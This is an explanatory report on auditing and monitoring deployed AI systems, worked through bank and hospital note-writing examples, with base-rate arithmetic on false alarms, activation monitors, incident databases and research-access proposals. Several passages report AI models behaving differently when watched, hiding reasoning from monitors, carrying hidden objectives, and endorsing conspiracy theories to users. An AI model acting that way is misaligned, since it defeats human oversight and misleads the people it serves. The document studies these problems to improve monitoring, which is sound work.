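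*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A published level would let a bank tell a light review from a deep one without reading either in full.

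The levels would also show how much it costs to be confident in a system. One of the largest AI companies may be able to afford six embedded staff, but no small bank could pay for that kind of scrutiny of an assistant that answers questions about fees. A small bank could afford 3,000 well-chosen questions, a person to spend 50 hours marking the answers, and an outsider to check a sample of the marks.

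## Why is it hard to monitor AI systems after release?

Even 3,000 well-marked answers show only how the bank's assistant behaved on the day of the test. To find out how it behaves six months later, the bank has to monitor it in use, and experts do not yet agree on how to do that. The fullest account of the difficulties is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It collects the views of people who build, buy, test and study AI systems, and compares them with the published research.

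### How NIST gathered its evidence

The centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 invited outsiders and one for 157 participants in NIST's AI Consortium. It credits about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. An appendix gives the total as over 250, but the three attendance figures add up to 216. The centre also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others from citations and attendees' suggestions, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and papers by topic.

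This method can show which problems people run into, but not how common or serious they are. Rao and colleagues did not measure how well any monitor works. They also did not record the workshops, so their quotations come from notes and are nearly verbatim.

The evidence is from the first half of 2025, before most of today's AI agents existed, but its main finding still seems to hold. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, many monitoring techniques are new, and experts have a poor understanding of how well they work.

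### Six things to monitor

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. To see what each involves, suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI assistant that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes for doctors to correct and sign.

| Category | What it covers | A signal the hospitals could record |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of sampled notes with the right drugs and doses |
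| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent | Time from the end of a consultation to the draft |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Share of drafts that doctors sign without a change |
| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | Number of referral letters with hidden instructions |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Share of recordings deleted by the legal deadline |
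| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Gap in error rates between patients who need an interpreter and those who do not, across all the hospitals |

The time to the draft, which a computer logs automatically, is probably the easiest of these to record, but it doesn't measure whether the note is right. Attendees were worried about this "streetlight effect", in which people look where the data are rather than where the problem is.

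Some signals are easy to record but hard to interpret. If the share of drafts that doctors leave unchanged rises from 40% to 60%, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading them. The hospitals could find out by comparing a sample of the unchanged drafts with the recordings.

### What practitioners worry about

Human factors accounted for a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, which focused more on security. Both gave relatively little attention to operations and compliance. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be under-researched.

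That is plausible, but the comparison is rough. The centre counted every quotation from the workshops, but it counted each relevant paper in the literature only once, however many relevant excerpts it contained. One talkative attendee could therefore raise the workshop count a good deal. The difference may also reflect what is practical to study. Researchers can attack a model in a laboratory, but they need access to a real clinic to learn how doctors treat its drafts.

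Attendees wanted to know who uses a system and how using it changes people's behaviour. For example, a doctor may learn to state each dose slowly and clearly because the assistant mishears mumbled ones. The error rate then falls although the software has not changed, and rises again when a temporary doctor takes over the clinic.

Asking users directly can also give misleading results. One attendee said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 doctors are unhappy with the assistant. If 20% of them reply and 2% of the others do, the hospitals will receive 20 complaints and 18 favourable answers. More than half of the replies will be negative, even though 90% of the doctors are content.

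### No agreed measure

Attendees said they had no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the tools on sale. Without a common method, organisations cannot compare their results. One hospital might count every factual slip and find errors in 12% of notes, while another counts only errors that could change a patient's treatment and finds 0.5%. Neither would know which has the better assistant. They would also have no accepted threshold for stepping in.

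A single standard would be hard to write because the right measure depends on the use. An orthopaedic note must name the correct knee, while a psychiatric note may need to preserve how a patient described a feeling. A vendor's accuracy figure from one of these clinics may therefore be a poor guide to performance in the other. Attendees added that an organisation cannot easily build one monitoring tool for all its systems when every use has its own metrics.

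Variable outputs make any measure harder to interpret, because a reviewer cannot tell from one bad note whether the fault is rare or regular. Suppose a hospital checks 500 notes a month and normally finds errors in 2% of them, or ten notes. It will find 15 or more by chance in about one month out of twelve. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 3%, it would need to check about 3,800 notes before the rise and 3,800 after it. One attendee described the uncertainty in monitoring results as "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

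Each check also requires a right answer to compare the note with. Rao and colleagues cite research on digital health that found right answers in real use are often late, costly or unavailable. An allergy missing from a note may be discovered only when another doctor prescribes the drug a year later. Software can cheaply detect changes in the inputs, such as when more consultations take place by telephone. This is a useful warning of drift, but somebody still has to check whether the notes have got worse.

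### Nobody sees the whole system

Letting more people read the records would produce more right answers, but medical records are confidential. One compromise is to share only summaries. Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study how people use its models, reports patterns across many conversations, and its developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. The assistant's maker might learn from a summary that cardiology notes often contain wrong doses. To find the cause, its engineers would need to know what the doctor said and what the assistant heard, which the summary would leave out. Removing names does not always protect people, because times and details of activity can still identify them.

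Even without privacy rules, no single company would see the whole system. If the assistant's notes begin to omit allergies, the hospital cannot tell whether the developer changed the underlying model, the assistant's maker changed its instructions to that model, or somebody installed a worse microphone. The parts of the system may also keep separate logs that are hard to combine.

Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the model's training data, and the team without that access failed. A hospital that rents an AI assistant usually lacks that access too.

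A hospital may not know which AI systems its staff use. Attendees mentioned employees who have an approved tool but use personal accounts to ask AI services some questions. The hospital's monitoring would miss those conversations.

### Updates, incentives and cost

Software updates limit how long any finding remains useful. At 500 notes a month, the hospital would take nearly eight months to check 3,800. If the maker replaces the model every three months, the hospital will never check enough notes from one version to detect that rise from 2% to 3%. Before switching on each new feature, attendees also had to work out whether they could monitor it and whether it complied with their policies.

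Companies often have little reason to improve monitoring. Attendees said that customers must want monitoring before anyone will pay for it, and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Disclosure can also expose a company to legal claims or reveal trade secrets. A hospital may therefore discover a fault in its notes without learning that other hospitals had already found the same one.

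Monitoring also costs money and needs people who understand AI. An organisation without such people may choose the wrong signals to track and become overconfident. Administration also causes delays. One attendee said that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one that is exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

### Why most alarms are false

Checking a sample of notes can show roughly how often they are wrong, but it will miss most of the wrong ones. To catch most of them, the hospitals need software that screens every note. Suppose the hospitals produce a million notes a year, of which 1,000 contain a harmful error. The software catches 90% of the harmful notes and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

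| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful notes | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless notes | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are real, or about one in twelve. In general, if *p* is the share of notes that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless notes that it flags, then:

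*Share of flags that are real* = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

This is called the base-rate problem. Harmless notes outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a low error rate on the harmless notes produces most of the alarms. The problem gets worse as the assistant improves, because it writes fewer harmful notes. If only 100 of the million notes were harmful, about one flag in 112 would be correct.

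At two minutes a flag, the reviewers would spend about 363 hours a year on this, which a group of hospitals could manage. The effect on their attention is a bigger concern. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 92% of the time, and people who see eleven false alarms for every real one tend to become less careful. If the reviewers wrongly dismiss three in ten of the real alarms, the hospitals will catch 63% of the 1,000 harmful notes, even though the monitor flags 90% of them.

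The number of flags is also a poor guide to safety. If harmful notes doubled to 2,000, the total would rise by only 8%, to 11,780. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1% instead, that would add slightly more flags. A manager who watched only the total could easily confuse a dangerous change in the assistant with a trivial one in the monitor.

The hospitals also cannot easily confirm that the monitor catches 90% of harmful notes. The 100 it misses are scattered among 989,110 unflagged notes, so reviewers who read 1,000 of those at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one. Planting notes with known errors, as the bank could do with its filters, takes much less work, but how well it works depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

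### Getting better alarms

One remedy is to have a second monitor recheck the flags. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, it would pass on 810 real alarms and about 100 false ones. Nearly nine in ten alarms would then be real, but the hospitals would miss 190 harmful notes instead of 100. The mistakes would probably not be independent, because two language models may both miss a misheard drug name that seems plausible.

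Screening only the riskiest notes may work better. Suppose 100,000 of the notes change a prescription, and these contain 800 of the 1,000 harmful errors. The same monitor would produce 720 real alarms and 992 false ones, so 42% of alarms would be real, and reviewers would have 84% fewer to read. However, the hospitals would catch 720 harmful notes instead of 900. NIST's *New Report* lists whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk as an open question. Based on these figures, it makes sense where an organisation can tell in advance which uses are risky and its reviewers are short of time.

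People cannot read everything AI systems produce, so organisations increasingly use language models to review it. Attendees asked how to combine these models with human judgement, but they had no settled answer, and there was none in the literature.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor with fewer false alarms would reduce the problem at its source. Most monitors read a model's answers and often the reasoning it writes before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects this text to become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that someone is monitoring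 it. Rao and colleagues identify such deception as the main barrier specific to security monitoring.

Anthropic inspects activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey reported that the company now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into words. But these are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

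The reasons become clearer from a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May. It uses two language models. The first turns a list of activations, *h*, into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the list from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt list, *ĥ*, as close as possible to the original, by minimising the average of:

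‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The text therefore has to contain information about the activations. The trained pairs reached 60 to 80% on a scale where 0% means always guessing the average and 100% means a perfect copy.

The method has helped to explain odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the texts suggested that it was fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In a separate test, AI auditors using the method could find the root cause of a model's misbehaviour without seeing its training data, which the team in the earlier experiment had failed to do.

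However, training does not directly reward the texts for being true. They are usually right about the general theme but can contain false details, such as the name of a king whom the passage never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring points in the text are more likely to be correct. In the hospital, such a monitor might rightly raise an alarm about an allergy but name the wrong drug, so someone would still have to compare the alarm with the recording.

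Only someone who runs the model can inspect its activations. A hospital that rents its assistant must rely on the developer to inspect them, and on the developer's public account of how well the inspection works. METR's review of Anthropic suggests that such accounts can be too favourable. A hospital that ran an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, could inspect the activations itself, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released tools for several such models. But the developer could not then see how people use its model. One workshop attendee described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

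### Why incident counts are not rates

Organisations that cannot learn enough from their own systems can look for failures elsewhere. Rao and colleagues name three public collections: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the tracker, classifies reported incidents by type of risk, cause, severity of harm, people affected and alleged developer, among other things.

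Collections of AI incidents can show that a type of failure is possible. A hospital that reads about an assistant inventing a diagnosis can add a similar case to its own tests. But a count of incidents cannot establish how often systems fail, because that also depends on how many failures went unreported and how much people used each system.

Suppose a database lists 12 incidents for one note-writing assistant and three for another. If the first has written 60 million notes and the second 3 million, the reported rates are 0.2 and 1 per million notes, so the product with fewer listed incidents has a reported rate five times as high. The share of incidents that become public may also differ. If it were one in ten for the first product and one in a hundred for the second, the true rates would be 2 and 100 per million.

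Trends in the counts are also hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it or that journalists have taken more interest. Attendees observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic failures over dull ones such as outdated doses. Each database also has its own criteria, and the term "AI incident" still has no clear definition. Combining the databases would therefore mix different kinds of event and count some twice.

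Some harms never appear as a distinct incident. If an assistant makes the notes of patients with strong accents slightly less complete, thousands of people may get slightly worse care, but no single patient would know. Rao and colleagues cite a proposal to collect individual reports and look for patterns across them. This approach could reveal such a harm if patients knew they could report and found reporting easy. Otherwise, the reports would have the same bias as the pop-up survey.

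Companies that want to report a problem may not know where to send it. Attendees were unsure whether to report a model's bad behaviour to the same place as an ordinary security flaw, and Rao and colleagues cite researchers who found no central body to receive reports.

### What the frameworks ask for

The frameworks described earlier all call for some form of monitoring. Each request depends on something that many practitioners say they lack.

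| Request | What an organisation needs to meet it | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72: judge whether a high-risk system still meets the requirements | Right answers to compare with real outputs | Right answers are late, costly or missing |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: report serious incidents | A way to trace harm to the AI system | Logs are scattered, and "incident" has no settled meaning |
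| NIST's risk framework: track risks, with numbers where possible | Suitable measures and thresholds | They are unsure what to measure and when to act |
| ISO/IEC 42001: check controls through measurement and internal audit | A method that auditors can judge | They have no trusted standard for methods |
| AI TRiSM: inspect live answers and stop those that break policy | A monitor with known error rates, and people to review its flags | Human review is costly and hard to scale |

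Like the bank with its certificate, the hospitals could formally meet many of these requests by logging every note and discussing a dashboard each month, and still not know whether one note in 50 or one in 5,000 contains a harmful error.

A framework could require an organisation to state its system's estimated error rate, how uncertain that estimate is and how many errors its monitor misses, without prescribing a monitoring method. Weak monitoring would show up much faster in these figures than in a description of the process. There are good reasons to leave the method open, because the right measures depend on how a system is used, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that today's standards may be inadequate within a year. The European Commission could ask for the figures in its guidance on monitoring plans, due in September 2027.

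Attendees also asked who can act on what monitoring finds. The hospital can switch the assistant off but cannot fix the model, and the developer that could fix it may never see the faulty notes. A contract could require the assistant's maker to announce updates in advance, keep the old version available for comparison and pass reports on to the developer. A small clinic has little power to negotiate such terms, so it would probably need to buy jointly with other clinics or rely on a regulator to require them.

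## What research on AI in everyday use is missing?

A clinic too small to negotiate with its supplier could still learn from research on how similar assistants perform elsewhere, but such research is scarce. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for it among 9,439 papers on generative AI and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and come from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington).

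### Counting the papers

Strauss and colleagues took most of the papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex has nothing from Anthropic and omits papers that appear only on company websites, so they added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites.

To find the safety research, the researchers kept only papers with a word such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation" in the title or abstract, which removed about half. They then used an OpenAI language model to identify which of the remaining papers were actually about safety or reliability, and to assign each of those to one of eight categories, such as ethics and bias, or alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Separately, they searched titles and abstracts for keywords on eight high-risk uses and harms.

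Computer science papers can have dozens of authors from several institutions, so the researchers divided credit for each paper among those institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, the sample has 1,527 company papers, including 255 on safety, and 3,578 university papers, including 438 on safety.

High-risk uses and harms made up 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers.

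| Area | Company papers | University papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 85% |
| Behavioural effects, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
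| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 94% |

None of the behavioural papers covered addiction to AI or relationships with it. Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering. Judging by their titles, two are about the review of Google's advertisements, one is about toxic posts and one is about discussions in open-source software projects. A bank would probably learn little from them about how often a filter stops a chatbot's bad answers.

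Company safety research concentrated on alignment and testing. Those choices influence the whole field because other researchers cite company papers often. The companies' papers had 119,845 citations and the universities' papers had 78,858, although the universities published more than twice as many. The true gap is probably wider, since the data omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations.

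### How solid is the finding?

The 4% and 6% are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of the safety papers. Applying the last column of the table to the counts gives roughly 114 safety papers on these areas, or about 16% of all the safety papers. That is still a minority, but it suggests less neglect than the smaller percentages do. The same column shows that about three-quarters of the medical papers are not safety research, so the table overstates how much research there is on the dangers of AI in medicine.

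The keywords were narrow. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so one about "patients" and "diagnosis" might not have counted. The behavioural keywords included "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion" but not "loneliness" or "dependence".

The categories also favour the conclusion. Strauss and colleagues defined alignment as work before deployment, so a study of how a released chatbot flatters its users could be counted as alignment. They acknowledge that this happened to several papers, which is why they counted behavioural papers separately. They also used two language models to classify the testing papers, and only 15 to 35% were labelled as dealing substantively with systems in use. They do not report comparing the models' labels with human ones.

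The sample left out some relevant work because the researchers excluded system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. These can contain evidence from real use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points to an OpenAI system card addendum on ChatGPT's effects on mental health. Companies may also keep their findings private. Google DeepMind's output of papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was withholding work from competitors. If so, companies may have studied everyday use without publishing the results, and the clinic would still lack that evidence.

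Six US universities also cannot represent the world's medical research, and the sample ends before AI agents became common. The November 2026 experiments on teams of agents, described earlier, would have been unusual in that sample, though they used artificial tasks rather than real work.

The percentages are therefore too rough to rely on, but the lowest counts would still be low after a large correction. Even if the search missed four in five of the companies' behavioural papers, the true total would be only 30, or 2% of the companies' output.

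### Incentives, extreme risks or missing data?

Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial incentives for the missing research. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its product may lose customers and help people who are suing it. They also blame a focus on extreme risks. Much alignment research grew out of the fear that a powerful model could cause a catastrophe by itself, which draws attention to the model and away from the products people use.

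The study did not test either explanation. The university results count against the first, because academics' share was only two points higher even though they have no chatbot to sell. A more likely explanation is that academics have reason to publish but lack the data, which companies hold and have little reason to release. If so, more research grants would do little good unless they came with access to that data.

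A defender of the companies could reply that work before release prevents harm in use. If better training halves the number of drug doses a model invents, every clinic that uses the model benefits, including those that don't monitor it. The defender could add that catastrophic risks have to be studied before a catastrophe happens.

Both points are fair, but neither removes the need to check. A clinic's error rate also depends on its microphones and on the instructions the assistant's maker wrote. Strauss and colleagues point out that a developer's own app may have safeguards that are missing when another company builds on the same model through an API, the interface that lets other software use it. Without measurements from clinics, the developer cannot know whether its training halved the errors there. Counting papers cannot settle how much effort should go to each kind of research.

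### What usage data has added

Since the sample ended, AI companies have published several large studies of real conversations. One is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. The team used software to label more than a million conversations, which no researcher read. According to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to carry out a task, and about 30% of use was for work. The team compared the software's labels with human ones, according to Harvard Gazette (2025).

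The logs can show that someone asked about a medicine, but not whether the person took it. The study also left out business accounts and minors. Leaving out minors matters because, as Strauss and colleagues note, the lawsuits over the chatbot company Character.ai concern teenagers.

An OpenAI study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), came closer to measuring the effects of use by combining usage data with a 28-day randomised trial that measured participants' well-being. Very heavy users tended to show signs of emotional dependence and to socialise less. But the trial assigned people a version of ChatGPT and instructions for using it, not an amount of use, so it doesn't establish whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use ChatGPT more.

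*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and academic co-authors, searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for any that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could have up to 10,000 such cases daily.

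Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they could see what a user did after Claude's response only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. They therefore measured mostly the potential for harm. Among the outcomes they could see, some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of these users expressed no regret.

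They also studied more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common over the period, and the researchers could not establish why. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that judged its assistant by user ratings could therefore make this problem worse while its ratings rose.

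This is the kind of behavioural research that Strauss and colleagues found missing, and Anthropic published it even though it was unflattering. Sharma and colleagues also released their prompts and classification scheme so that other companies could repeat the analysis. Outsiders can check the method but can't rerun it on the same private conversations.

All three studies cover consumers who chat with an AI developer's own product. None of them would include the bank's customer-service assistant or the hospitals' note-writer, which other companies build on a developer's model.

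Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 providers of foundation models (another name for general-purpose models), finds the same imbalance. The public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, for example, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown.

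### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues track how much AI developers disclose. The latest edition of their index, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two people score each indicator independently, and the companies can then correct or add to the record.

The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed much more about their acceptable use policies, where they averaged 69%, than about how customers actually use their models (25%), the models' impact (29%) or monitoring after release (43%).

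The fall from 58 to 41 is not a reliable measure of how much companies' secrecy changed, because only nine of the 100 indicators are unchanged, many of the others are stricter, and the index now includes four companies it had not scored before. Some companies did withdraw information, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Companies have also become less cooperative. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

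A high score is not always informative either, because a company can earn a point by disclosing that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, say they know little about how intensively their customers use their models or for what. That disclosure is honest and useful, but it doesn't show the public how people use the models.

### Proposals for access

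Strauss and colleagues propose that companies open some of their telemetry to outsiders when an AI system has a high-risk use. A company would supply three feeds: logs of events with privacy protection, traces of each step the system took, and a record of the model's version, training methods and known limitations. Access would come in tiers:

- Verified academics would get samples of limited size.
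- Accredited auditors would see more, under confidentiality agreements.
- Regulators could compel a company to hand over what they need.

Suppose the hospitals' assistant starts writing wrong doses. An academic might notice from a sample that dose errors rose in June. An auditor could follow the traces and find that the errors began when the developer replaced the model. If a patient came to harm, a regulator could demand the full record of that consultation. At present, all three would have to rely on whatever the companies chose to share.

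The proposal includes legal protection, because neither companies nor researchers will take part if it invites lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues compare it with the suspicious activity reports that US banks must file with the government about possible crimes. The law protects banks from civil suits over reports they file in good faith, and punishes banks that fail to report. The comparison fits sharing data with regulators better than sharing it with academics, since a bank may not reveal that such a report exists.

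### Privacy, secrecy and liability

Patients have not agreed to let strangers study their consultations, even with the names removed. Strauss and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a published result hardly depends on any one person's data. If each person can add at most one to a count, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/*ε*, where a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. With *ε* = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14. Noise of that size would barely change a national count of 10,000 wrong doses, but it could easily hide a rise from 5 to 15 at one clinic.

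Adding noise also works much better for counts than for the notes and recordings researchers would need to explain a wrong dose. A secure room where approved researchers can study records but not copy them would suit notes and recordings better, though studies would be slower and smaller.

Companies reasonably worry that traces could reveal trade secrets, such as the instructions a bank has written for its assistant or which of a developer's products are growing. Confidentiality agreements would protect these details, but an auditor bound by one may be unable to publish the evidence for a worrying conclusion, as happened with METR's review of Anthropic's research.

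Liability is the hardest objection because the two kinds of legal protection affect other people very differently. Protecting researchers who test a system in good faith does little harm to anyone else, but protecting companies from claims over whatever their logs reveal could leave an injured patient without compensation. A narrower protection, based on the rule for banks, would shield a company from liability for sharing the data but not for the harm itself. Companies might find that insufficient, since a patient's lawyer could still use the data to work out where to look for evidence.

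Strauss and colleagues expect the cost to be minimal, because monitoring tools such as OpenTelemetry and Langfuse already record traces in similar formats. They are probably right about sending the data, but protecting patients' identities, vetting applicants and answering their questions would take much more work.

### What researchers can get now

At least one developer, OpenAI, accepts requests for usage data. Applicants to its *Economic Research Exchange* state on the form whether their project needs approved data from ChatGPT, the API, Codex or another product, and how detailed the data must be. API data could help fill the gap left by the consumer studies. But OpenAI decides what data to approve, and applicants must explain why their project suits a programme on economics, so a study of whether ChatGPT is addictive might not fit.

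Other programmes give researchers the product but not data on how other people use it. OpenAI has offered free ChatGPT access to 100,000 academics, mainly in mathematics and the sciences. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) says the offer does not meet a central request from people who study AI itself, who want model weights and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting the weights helps prevent misuse. Five of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclose that they give outside researchers free use of their models through the API. With that access, researchers can test how a model answers their own questions, but they cannot learn what patients or bank customers ask.

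Users can also donate their conversations, as they did for WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats. Researchers can read these chats in full without a company's permission, but volunteers probably leave out their most private ones, the kind in which Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates of potential harm.

Organisations that use AI at work may be a better source of data than its developers. For example, a group of hospitals that uses an AI assistant to draft notes has the recordings, the drafts and the notes that doctors signed, and it could let a university study them under the usual rules for research on patients. The results would cover only one assistant in one group of hospitals, but the researchers could see what the doctors changed and what happened to the patients afterwards, which no developer can learn from its chat logs.
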